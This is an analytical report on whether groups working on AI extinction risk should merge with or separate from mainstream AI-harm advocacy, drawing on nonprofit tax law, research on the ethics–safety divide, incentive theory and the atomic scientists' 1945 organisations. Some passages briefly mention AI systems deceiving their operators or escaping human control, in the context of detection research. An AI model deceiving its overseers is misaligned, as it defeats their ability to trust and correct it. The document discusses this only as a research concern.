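# One organisation or two: combining mainstream advocacy with work on existential risk

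## The question and the forms an answer can take

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 1945 scientists, philosophers and campaigners have founded organisations to reduce such risks, at first from nuclear weapons and later from nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). These technologies also raise problems that the public and policymakers already accept as real and current, and many of the same people work on those too. Founders have disagreed about whether one organisation should do both kinds of work, and some have changed their minds.

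A founder has to choose what to say and under which organisation's name. Suppose that five people believe advanced AI could end the human species. Most of the legislators and donors they visit would rather talk about voice-cloning fraud, or about software that screens job applicants unfairly. The five can raise extinction and these other issues in every meeting. They can set up a second organisation for the other issues and keep the original one for extinction. Or they can talk only about extinction and leave the rest to whoever already works on it. The choice affects what donors think they are paying for, whom the group can hire, and which officials will agree to see it.

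### Terms

An engineered disease that killed every human being would be an existential catastrophe. One that killed a million people would be terrible but not existential, because humanity would recover. In the glossary of *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) note that researchers on algorithmic harm also apply "existential" to threats to the existence of particular people or communities. In this report, the word refers to threats to humanity as a whole.

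Mainstream issues are the problems that the public and policymakers already accept, such as a hiring program that rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. Many authors call these "near-term" issues and set them against "long-term" ones, but the labels have aged badly. Bristow and her or his colleagues would be the wrong people to blame for them: 

they object to "near-term" because bias and inequality will last for the foreseeable future, and to "long-term" because uncontrolled AI could do serious harm within a decade. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, adds that forecasts have moved. The most respected estimate of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI three decades away, and by 2024 many forecasters near the leading laboratories were speaking of less than ten years. "Mainstream" describes acceptance, whatever the date of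 the harm, and acceptance can change. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the concern with extreme AI risk itself as moving "from niche to mainstream" after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

Eschatological means concerned with the end or ultimate fate of humanity. The word comes from theology and is not meant mockingly here. A leaflet warning that AI could kill everyone has an eschatological message, unlike one about wrongful arrests based on faulty face recognition.

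Mission drift is a gradual change in the aims an organisation actually pursues, away from those it was founded for. If a group founded to prevent extinction accepts one privacy grant after another until its staff choose every project for its value to privacy, its mission has drifted. Dilution is a fall in the share of effort or message given to an aim the organisation still holds. If ten people work on extinction and the group hires ten more to work on fraud, the share of staff working on extinction falls from all to half, though their number stays at ten. Dilution may therefore leave the original aim unharmed, and drift can begin without any visible fall in spending.

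### Four forms

The possible answers run from complete union to complete separation, and four forms cover most of the range.

- A dual-purpose organisation pursues mainstream issues and existential risk together, as one body. The five founders would have a fraud team and an extinction team, with one board above both.
- A spin-off is a new legal entity made from part of an existing organisation's work. Here it takes the mainstream work but keeps the long-term concern in view: the founders' fraud laboratory might favour research that would also help people detect an AI system deceiving its operators.
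- Two linked bodies share people or funders, while each has its own aims. A director may sit on both boards, or one foundation may pay for both.
- Two unconnected bodies have no common staff, board or funder. The founders work only on extinction, and a consumer group they have never met works on fraud.

These forms overlap. "Spin-off" describes where an organisation came from, and a spin-off may keep its parent's director for years or lose all contact within months. A single organisation can also keep its work separate internally. Bristow and colleagues recommend what they call holistic institutions, in which different teams or departments handle different concerns, so that colleagues who disagree about priorities need not leave. Their example is government, where existing agencies can each take part of the work, but a charity of five people has less room for separate departments.

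### Separation on paper and in practice

Registering a second organisation is easy to do and easy for others to verify, but it may change very little. Mayer (2024) explains in *Nonprofit Corporations & Politics* that two nonprofit corporations can have identical boards, share employees, offices and suppliers, and use similar names, yet still count as separate under American tax law. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, asks mainly that they divide shared costs reasonably and that neither pay for activity it could not lawfully fund directly. If they comply, the IRS does not attribute the acts of one to the other.

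Mayer's examples show that trade associations with legally separate charities can use them for very different work. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, shares a chief executive with its charitable foundation, which works partly to educate the public about the good that businesses do. That work could easily strengthen the Chamber's lobbying. The National Association of Realtors also has charitable affiliates, but one of them is a small foundation that pays mainly for education outside the United States, which could not easily help the association lobby.

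Separation in practice is the degree to which two legally distinct bodies also differ in staff, board, funders, premises and message. Two groups may be separate in some of these respects but not others, for example by renting offices in different cities while depending on the same donor for nearly all their money. American election law uses a test closer to this than to legal separation. As Mayer describes it, regulators look for coordination between a spender and a candidate, including informal requests and consultation. Where they find it, they usually treat the spending as a contribution to the candidate, even if the candidate has no legal control over it. A visitor to a website shared by two affiliated groups cannot readily apply either test, and may reasonably take them for one organisation.

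### Charities and lobbying bodies in the United States

Some groups divide because of US tax law rather than how the public hears their message. Section 501(c) of the tax code sets out the main classes of tax-exempt organisation, and two of them recur in the cases. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. Donors to a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation get no such deduction, but the IRS allows the organisation to make lobbying its primary or even sole activity, and to take part in election campaigns as long as this remains a secondary activity.

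Chung (2024), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, sets out how much lobbying a charity may do. By default, lobbying must form "no substantial part" of its activities, a test with no fixed threshold. Many charities may instead choose a limit based on their yearly expenditure: 20% of the first $500,000, 15% of the second, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, with lobbying capped at $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying and pays a 25% tax on any excess. Only $62,500 of the $250,000 can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that under 2% of eligible charities use this option.

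The two legal classes differ in how much lobbying they allow, not in whether they cover mainstream issues or existential risk. A charity may publish nonpartisan research on human extinction and discuss the danger in general terms without this counting as lobbying. If its staff urge legislators to pass a particular bill, that work counts towards the charity's lobbying limit, whether the bill concerns extinction or privacy. A group that wants both tax-deductible gifts for research and the freedom to lobby without limit therefore needs two bodies, even if both publish the same material.

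The organisation could also look for partners. Alliance for Justice's *The Connection* (2018), a legal guide for advocacy groups, advises a charity that needs to lobby more either to build alliances with existing 501(c)(4) organisations or to form its own affiliate. The 2024 edition (Schadler and Ratliff, 2024) warns that a second entity raises costs and administrative burdens and does not suit every group.

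Congress enacted the lobbying limit in 1934, so it was already in force when the atomic scientists, the earliest case, organised eleven years later. The ban on charities taking part in election campaigns followed in 1954. When the Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limit in *Regan v. Taxation with Representation* (1983), Justice Blackmun wrote that he agreed only because a charity could so easily keep a lobbying affiliate. By that reasoning, which Mayer says later decisions endorsed, the limit is constitutional partly because charities can use the paired structure.

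### "Ethics" and "safety" in AI

In AI, a founder who wants to combine the two kinds of work also faces two research communities that grew up apart. Campos and Schiff trace the safety community to a small circle around two institutes. One was the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The other was Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Members of the circle drew on transhumanism, a hopeful view of a "post-human" future, and later on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. They treated the danger chiefly as the technical problem of making a very capable machine pursue human goals. Their money came first from a few private donors and later mainly from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which had granted $330 million to the field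 by 2023.

AI ethics grew out of other fields, including computing ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. Its researchers concentrated on discrimination, accountability and the power of those who deploy automated systems. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers often attribute a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for the cause in the institutions that build old inequities into new systems.

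The quarrel became prominent in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but some ethics researchers objected that it favoured speculative dangers over harms already under way. Soon afterwards Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google and spoke about the risks of AI. Campos and Schiff report that critics recalled he had not reacted this way when Google forced out the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Häggström expected to find equal hostility on both sides, but found that calls for the other camp to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He acknowledges that he mostly sympathises with the safety side.

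Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They collected 6,442 papers in the two fields from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified the researchers by keywords in their papers, and mapped who had written with whom. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same category. In the network, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

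That is good evidence of a gap in collaboration, but weaker evidence that the two fields are closed to each other. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% were classed as "mixed" because their work matched keywords from both lists. The best-connected 1% of authors carry 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration is a property of the network as a whole. Co-authorship data also cannot show who reads whose work.

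Bristow and colleagues reject the division as a "false binary". They argue that the names "ethics" and "safety" are misleading, because concern for distant generations is an ethical position and a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people it harms. Security specialists, open-source developers and those who want faster progress fit neither camp, and people who agree about extinction may disagree about regulation or the power of large companies. The paper still describes the two communities as far apart on how likely AI is to escape human control, and on whether to give priority to the greatest number of people, including future people, or to those who now bear the heaviest burdens. But both tend to want stronger regulation and to distrust companies' assurances.

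Campos and Schiff, who use the two labels, concede that they mischaracterise many individuals. They also cite a proposal by the researchers Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone to replace the single divide with separate scales for what a person cares about. These run from present to future effects, from well-established to uncertain ones, from extreme risks to risks of every size, and from the AI of today to that of some later stage. Someone can then be at the "safety" end of one scale and the "ethics" end of another.

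A founder's choice of which issues to work on is different from the choice of which community to hire from. A dual-purpose organisation could employ only safety researchers and have them study fraud, while two separate organisations could each recruit from both the ethics and safety communities.

### What to ask of each case

Seven cases test these forms: the atomic scientists after 1945; the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology; the Singularity Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality; GiveWell and Open Philanthropy; university centres at Cambridge and Georgetown; the Future of Life Institute; and the campaign groups Encode, ControlAI and MIRI. The same four questions apply to each case.

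The first question is what the founders separated. A new charter shows little by itself, so the answer has to come from the organisations' staff, boards, money, premises and publications. The second question is why the founders separated them. A tax rule may explain a split that later admirers attribute to strategy, and the reasons people gave at the time deserve more weight than those they gave after the result was known.

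Another question is what happened to each kind of work. Growth in the mainstream work doesn't prove that the existential-risk work gained or lost by it. Even a clear decline could have several causes, and there is no otherwise identical organisation that chose differently to compare against. The last question is what the organisation told outsiders, including whether a donor to the mainstream body, or an official who took its advice, could have learned that its founders were also trying to prevent human extinction.

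## The arguments for separating and for combining

### Credibility

The oldest worry about combining the two kinds of work is that a ministry that trusts a group's advice on software used in hiring may trust it less after reading, on the same website, that AI could kill everyone. This assumes that officials judge a group as a whole rather than claim by claim, and that many of them find talk of extinction strange. It also assumes that officials won't connect the two claims if they come from organisations with different names.

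The second assumption has some support. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote that his colleagues avoided work on very advanced machines because they might "risk losing our respectability". *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), an opinion piece in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, warns that a narrow focus on extinction can also put off practical legislators, to whom it may sound like science fiction.

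But which claims seem strange depends on the audience and changes over time. One reader of a 2022 forum debate on AI safety argued that the engineers who build AI see many critics of biased algorithms as "annoying scolds". On that view, a group working on extinction risk that wants engineers to listen should keep its distance from the mainstream issue. Another reader replied that people in research laboratories often regard such tactics as vaguely dishonest. Official views have also changed. In 2021 the US National Intelligence Council listed "runaway AI" among existential risks, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

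The third assumption is the weakest. A journalist who finds one director on both boards can link the two claims in a paragraph, and the mainstream body then has to explain both the strange claim about extinction and its own silence on the subject. The experiments described later address whether talk of extinction does lower trust in ordinary advice or distract from it.

### Clarity, and the dispute between Christiano and Casper

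A donor to an organisation with two aims cannot easily tell which one a gift will serve. Suppose a group plans to spend $100,000 of its general funds on fraud, and a donor then gives $100,000 for that work. The group can spend the gift on fraud, as promised, and move its own $100,000 to work on extinction risk. Separate accounts for each programme would show the shift afterwards but would not prevent it. Splitting into two organisations with separate donors would prevent it, unless both also relied on the same general funder, who could respond to the gift by shifting money from one organisation to the other.

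Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made a related argument about research in a December 2022 post titled *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications*. By alignment he meant the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction at around 10–20%, and thought alignment research could lower it. AI companies were also using alignment methods to make their chatbots very cautious and inoffensive. Christiano feared that users who disliked such chatbots might come to think this was what alignment meant and turn against the whole field. He did not object to testing the methods on existing systems, but he wanted to keep the research's reputation separate from decisions about what a chatbot may say, which he would leave to developers, customers and regulators.

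In *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, the researcher Stephen Casper agreed that the backlash Christiano described could happen, and called his post a reply rather than an objection. But he thought a different cause was far more important. People worried about extinction had dismissed those who work on present problems, and so turned natural allies into critics. Casper called this "empirically, overwhelmingly clear", which overstates his evidence of some recent bad press and a number of conversations with sympathetic outsiders who had felt dismissed. A deep learning researcher who commented on the post also reported feeling dismissed.

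The two men then discussed a concrete case, Christiano's group's work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to detect when an AI system gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. He said that a reviewer who thought the work was meant to prevent self-driving car crashes would find many of its technical choices very weird. Trying to please that reviewer would make the research worse. Other people might support the work because of the same misunderstanding, and Christiano considered it "kind of dishonest" to win support that way.

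Casper struggled to think of a tool that could find hidden flaws in a dangerous future system and yet be useless for a self-driving car. Another reader suggested a detector that checks whether a system is truthfully reporting what it knows, since a car that misjudges a junction is making a mistake, not deceiving anyone. Casper answered that the detector used contrastive probing, a general technique that researchers could apply to quite different problems. The disagreement, which both sides argued only from examples, then came down to whether progress comes from improving the general technique or from refinements that only make sense for a deceptive system. Improving the technique would help cars and chatbots alike, so one team could serve both purposes. The refinements would help only the long-term work, and there Christiano's worry about the wrong reviewers has real force.

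### Freedom to state the extreme view

The one demand Christiano did want to press in public was that developers should not build and release systems with a significant risk of killing everyone. A group that also runs a fraud programme may soften or postpone this demand because its partners may not want to be associated with it. Baum advises that emphasising near-term AI will often be advantageous, because engineers and policymakers are more interested in it. This is sensible advice for getting meetings, but if the group always follows it, the officials it meets may never hear about the danger it fears most.

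A separate body has less to lose and can speak bluntly, but it may be ignored. Its bluntness may also help or hurt more moderate groups, an effect that later experiments test and that is known as the radical flank effect. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) raises the more serious concern that if researchers quarrel in public over which danger matters, policymakers may begin to treat them all as competing interest groups and discount their advice.

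Speaking plainly does not end suspicion either. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying plainly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects the reactions, including those of several critics who saw the statement as a manoeuvre. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called it "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

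### Drift towards what can be counted

An organisation that campaigns on both privacy and extinction risk may gradually shift its effort towards privacy, even if nobody in it changes their mind about what matters most, because success on privacy is easier to demonstrate. It can count the privacy bills it amended, but the only sign of success in preventing extinction is the absence of a catastrophe that might never have happened anyway.

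The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out this problem for employers. They begin with schools. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, teachers will spend more time on the basic skills that tests measure and less on curiosity and creative thinking. In the model a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, written *t* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), at a private cost *C*(*t*). The efforts bring the employer a benefit *B*(*t*). The employer cannot see them directly, only imperfect signals *x*, and pays a wage

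*w* = *α*ᵀ*x* + *β*,

where *β* is a fixed salary and *α* is the list of bonus rates, one for each signal. The best contract makes

*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r* *α*ᵀΣ*α*

as large as possible, given that the worker will choose whatever efforts suit her. Here *r* stands for her dislike of risk and Σ for the errors in measurement. The last term is the cost of letting luck decide part of her pay.

Now suppose that an hour on one task tires her as much as an hour on another. She will split her time between them only if an extra hour earns her the same on both. If nobody can measure one of the tasks, an extra hour on it earns her nothing, so she will work on both only if an extra hour on the measurable task also earns her nothing.

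The following numbers are invented. An officer at a charity will gladly work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them. Beyond that she tires, and working *T* hours a week is as bad for her as losing (*T* − 40)²/2 dollars. Her directors can measure her hours on privacy perfectly but can't measure her hours on extinction risk. On a fixed salary, they ask for 20 hours of each and get them. They then offer a bonus of $5 for every hour of privacy work. She now works until the tiredness from another hour would outweigh $5, which happens at 45 hours, and spends all of them on privacy. The directors gain 25 hours of privacy work but lose all the work on extinction risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best contract has no bonus, even for a worker who is indifferent to risk.

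The directors do better if they hire a second, identical officer and give each of them one job.

| Arrangement for two officers | Extinction hours | Privacy hours |
|---|---|---|
| Both do both jobs on a fixed salary | 40 | 40 |
| Both do both jobs, with a $5 bonus for privacy hours | 0 | 90 |
| Each does one job, and only the privacy officer has the bonus | 40 | 45 |

If different people do the two jobs, the bonus can no longer draw anyone away from work on extinction, and it still adds five hours of work on privacy. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach the same result for a large number of small tasks, finding that each task should have one person responsible for it. If there are two workers, one should take the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weaker bonuses and a lighter load, and the other should take the tasks that are easiest to measure, with stronger bonuses, even if the two have identical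 abilities.

The same model can favour combination, however. When only task 1 is measurable and the worker puts some effort into both, the best bonus for it is

*α*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and *σ*₁² is the measurement error on the first. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ measures how much work on one task makes work on the other more tiring. If we ignore measurement error, the denominator equals 1. Suppose *B*₁ is $10 and *B*₂ is $12 (again invented). If the tasks do not affect each other, the ratio is zero and the best bonus is $10. If they compete for the worker's energy and the ratio is 0.5, the bonus falls to $4. If the privacy work makes the extinction work easier and the ratio is −0.5, the bonus rises to $16, because a reward for one task draws effort into both.

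Work on one task has to make the other easier for the worker herself. For example, a researcher who has learnt to catch fraudsters might find it easier to study deceptive AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom find no similar effect where two tasks only make each other's results more valuable. So a founder who says that success on privacy will make success in preventing extinction more valuable has not answered the argument from drift.

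All of this is about firms, so applying it to charities is an inference. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from electronics companies, which tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and from fast-food chains, which typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no bonus. Few charities pay staff for each report they produce, but a foundation that counts publications when deciding whether to renew a grant, or a newspaper that praises visible victories, rewards the measurable task in much the same way.

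The model also supports separate jobs more directly than separate organisations. Two officers under one board would be enough. A founder needs a second organisation only if the organisation is rewarded as a whole, as when the main donor judges everyone by the number of privacy reports. The second organisation would then also need a different donor, or its incentives would be the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", since real tasks cannot always be separated. For example, a single briefing to a legislator may serve both aims.

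In the same article, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should restrict side activities most tightly where the main work is hardest to measure and reward. By analogy, the directors of a group working on extinction risk could forbid their staff to take on privacy projects, which would be simpler than setting up a bonus scheme or a second organisation.

### Two studies of organisations with changing or double aims

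In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American polio charity behind the March of Dimes. Jonas Salk's vaccine, announced as effective in 1955, removed most of the charity's original purpose. Sills thought the volunteers' attachment to the organisation itself would help it outlive its first goal, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects. This change of goal was easy to judge because everyone could see that the first goal had largely been met. Work on existential risk has no such visible end, so if an existential-risk group takes up privacy instead, its donors cannot tell whether it has finished its original work or abandoned it.

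*Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado, 2010) compares two Bolivian microfinance banks, BancoSol and Los Andes, which both set out to help poor borrowers while earning enough to survive. BancoSol hired some people from social work and others from conventional banking, and the two groups fell into conflict. Los Andes mostly hired people with little work experience and trained them in its own way of lending, and it avoided much of that conflict. Recruitment and training therefore seem to matter as much as the number of aims. A dual-purpose AI group that hired established ethics researchers and established safety researchers would be recruiting the way BancoSol did. Two banks are a small sample, though, and managers can measure progress on both of a microfinance bank's aims by counting things such as loans repaid and borrowers reached, while an AI group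 has no comparable measure for its work on extinction risk.

### Shared methods and policy tools

The main argument for combining is that much of the work is the same. Baum (2016) made this argument in a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. An army may want a drone to attack terrorists without harming civilians. People may later want a superintelligent system to trade shares without physically attacking anyone. In both cases, a machine built for one purpose must avoid causing some other harm, and nobody knows how to guarantee that. Baum concluded that people should tackle both problems rather than debate which is more serious.

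His longer article of 2018 adds two more points of contact, the attitude of engineers and the knowledge of those who shape regulation. If engineers come to see benefiting society as part of their job, Baum argues, that attitude may last until today's distant dangers are close. Legal scholars and officials who learn how AI works in order to regulate self-driving cars will know more when more dangerous systems arrive. Casper gives similar examples. Safe self-driving cars would need better ways to detect unusual situations, and limits on AI weapons would need national and international law. Rules against discriminatory software would establish definitions of harm and legal hurdles that could also slow the release of a dangerous system.

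Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that work on near-term concerns and work on long-term concerns can help each other. Policies and collaborations formed now could shape long-term outcomes, and people who work on present problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who work on long-term ones. Stix and Maas add that present problems can leave a society more exposed to later ones, and that effects such as surveillance and automation will probably grow as AI improves.

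Christiano was not persuaded about policy, and told Casper that rules suited to catastrophic risk are "extremely different" from rules for autonomous weapons or discrimination, though some repurposing might be possible. A reader of Casper's post argued more generally that the reasons to prioritise long-term safety have little to do with the reasons to prioritise near-term safety, so it would be surprising if both led to the same projects. Shared tools are a good reason to do the shared work together, but a much weaker reason to fund the rest, which is the part a board has to decide on.

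Even the work the two causes share does not require a shared organisation. Stix and Maas borrow an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on an action without agreeing on their reasons for it. They recommend it where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical matter is urgent. One group might support compulsory audits of algorithms because audits expose discrimination, and another because they might expose a dangerous capability. Both can sign the same letter without persuading each other. Two unconnected organisations could cooperate in this way while keeping their own aims.

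Stix and Maas offer thin but interesting historical evidence. They credit unity for the success of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists and lawyers set standards for research on recombinant DNA, and of the campaign by technical and social scientists that helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Their contrasting example is nanotechnology in the early 2000s, where a public feud may have reduced the field's political influence. They chose the cases themselves and give each a short paragraph. All three concern agreement among experts, and none involves a comparison between one organisation and two.

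### Whether the two camps would sit at one table

Sætra and Danaher propose that both sides use corporate risk management. A company places each risk on a grid by its likelihood and impact, and decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it, or stop the activity that causes it. Human extinction by AI might be rated unlikely but very high in impact, and biased software almost certain but lower in impact. A chemical company's executives would find it normal to plan for a spill next month and the decline of their whole business in the same meeting. On this view, combining mainstream advocacy with work on existential risk is ordinary good management.

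The analogy assumes that everyone accepts the grid. Sætra and Danaher concede that some critics will not, because they see even the decision to discuss a risk as a political act that favours certain people and futures. The linguist Emily Bender has said that those who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of people concerned with present harm. Sætra and Danaher doubt that such critics would agree on a grid, but they have a slim hope of agreement on particular measures, such as audits and bans on military uses.

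AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that investigates automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the arithmetic that many existential-risk organisations use to set priorities. It makes this argument in a position paper of September 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp). To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one project will certainly protect 10,000 people from fraud and another has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. If only the 8 billion people now alive are counted, the second project saves 8,000 on average, fewer than the first protects. If a trillion people who might live later are added, it saves about a million, more than any realistic fraud project could protect. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two outlooks stay at odds "because one framework is designed to override the other".

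This argument matters for a fraud team inside such an organisation, because if the board ranks every project by expected lives saved, the team will exist only as long as it serves the extinction team. The board could avoid that by fixing each team's share of the budget in advance and ranking projects only within a team. It would then have to accept going against its own calculation. Loi and colleagues also point out that damage to human rights can weaken democracy, and with it a society's ability to act together against an existential threat. Even someone who cares only about survival could accept this argument for mainstream work, though the researchers say that part of their case needs empirical research.

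### A record on present problems

An organisation that has already made something safer can point to that record when people ask why they should believe what it says about extinction. Kasirzadeh makes this argument most directly, writing that visible short-term benefits can "legitimize and sustain" investment in work on existential risk. She points to aviation, where early aircraft inspections grew over decades into today's strict standards. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and roughly two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. If those papers represent the field, a group that does both kinds of work is following the field rather than disguising its purpose. However, much of the argument about extinction, including Christiano and Casper's, appears on internet forums, which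 a review of peer-reviewed papers does not cover.

The aviation comparison is limited because engineers were still alive after a crash to learn from it, which would not be true after extinction. Success against biased hiring software shows that a group is competent and honest, which is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the group's plan for superintelligence would work. The argument from a track record also conflicts with the argument from credibility. The fraud work can lend credibility to the extinction work only if the public knows that the same people do both, and then embarrassment over the extinction work can also damage the reputation of the fraud work.

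### Overheads

Two organisations need two boards, two sets of accounts and usually two directors. Schadler and Ratliff's warning about the cost of a second entity applies most to small groups. Suppose that running any organisation costs $150,000 a year in administration. With $600,000 to spend, one organisation uses a quarter of it on administration, and two use half. With $6 million, the shares are 2.5% and 5%, which most founders would hardly notice. A small new group therefore has a strong financial reason to stay as one organisation, at least at first. Two organisations can cut the cost by sharing an office, a bookkeeper and a director, but each thing they share makes them less separate in practice.

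### Honesty

Baum hopes that engineers who start to care about present harms will reflect on ethics, and that some will come to care about future generations as well. He published this idea openly. But if an organisation ran a privacy campaign on the same plan without telling its members, those who found out later might feel that they had joined a front, even if all the privacy work was genuine.

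Suspicions of a hidden purpose are already common. Sætra and Danaher report that Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have linked the concern with extinction to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Loi and colleagues describe a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. They call the placement a direct channel of influence, but they don't show that it changed Heinrich's views. The story still circulates as evidence of a hidden purpose, which suggests that it takes little to make people suspicious.

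The honesty argument therefore favours combination only to a limited extent. Two bodies make silence easier, because each website can be accurate without mentioning the other organisation. But a dual-purpose organisation can also hide its second aim by taking only the privacy leaflet to meetings, and two separate bodies can each publish a full account of their founders' motives. For example, the founders could put a plain notice on the fraud group's site, saying who pays for it and that the same people also work to prevent human extinction. Donors and officials would then know about the connection, but the founders would lose some of the credibility that they set up the second organisation to protect.

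## The atomic scientists after 1945: a lobby, a fund and a magazine

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs believed that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation. Within a year of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, they had started a lobby in Washington, a magazine in Chicago and a fundraising committee in Princeton. The lobby, now the Federation of American Scientists, and the magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, still exist. Albert Einstein chaired the fundraising committee, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which lasted about five years.

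### A law the scientists could win

The scientists first organised by laboratory. The Atomic Scientists of Chicago formed in September 1945, according to the University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the atomic scientists of Chicago records 1943-1955* (2007), and similar groups appeared at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. At the War Department's request, they said little in public for two months. Then, on 3 October, the department released the May-Johnson bill. As Garisto explains in *December 1945* (2021), the bill proposed a commission of military and civilian experts to control all atomic energy, and up to ten years in prison for breaches of secrecy.

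Senior scientists such as J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, backed this plan, but many younger ones feared it would make military control and wartime secrecy permanent. According to *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), a history thesis on the movement, people from every major bomb laboratory had gathered in Washington by 31 October to found a national federation.

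It was a modest lobby. Of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that November, only six were 35 or older, and the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says the office was small and had one secretary. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message* says *Newsweek* called the scientists the "reluctant lobby", partly because they disliked dragging science into politics. But they had strong allies. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, all supported civilian control of atomic energy. These allies could prefer civilian officials to generals without believing that the world might end, so this was a mainstream issue even though fear of annihilation had brought the scientists to it.

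The May-Johnson bill had in effect failed by December, when Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival. Congress spent months amending McMahon's bill as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, and opponents portrayed scientists who objected to the changes as possible spies. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, transferred the bomb programme from the army to a commission of five civilians.

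The Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* calls the organisation "instrumental" in this result. The scientists had so many allies that nobody can say how much of the victory was theirs. The victory was also more limited than it looked. Secrecy remained so tight that in August 1954 a Federation of American Scientists newsletter (1954) was still reporting on a bill to let the United States share more atomic information, including non-military information, with allied countries. The civilian commission also built a far larger arsenal than the one it had inherited from the army.

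The scientists most wanted international control, an agreement to put the making of atomic weapons under an authority above individual nations. Drueding calls it the goal they "least understood how to pursue". The United States proposed a plan for it to the United Nations in 1946, but the Soviet Union would not agree, and within a few years the talks were deadlocked.

### The Emergency Committee's message

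Einstein announced the Emergency Committee in Princeton in May 1946. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) quotes the committee's members on their "inescapable responsibility" to explain atomic energy to their fellow citizens. The committee was also meant to raise money for other organisations that did similar work, according to SNAC's archive description, *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists*.

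In November 1946 the Committee opened a campaign for $1 million (Princeton Alumni Weekly, *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein*, 1946). The money would pay to spread six statements that the Committee regarded as facts. These included claims that no military defence against atomic bombs existed, that other nations could make the bombs for themselves, and that a new war would surely destroy civilisation. The last statement was that the only solution was international control and, ultimately, an end to war. In a fund appeal the following January, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists (1947) wrote that "there is no secret and there is no defense". In October 1947 Einstein went further and called for a world government in an open letter to the United Nations General Assembly. The Committee also helped the United World Federalists, an American group with that aim, to raise money.

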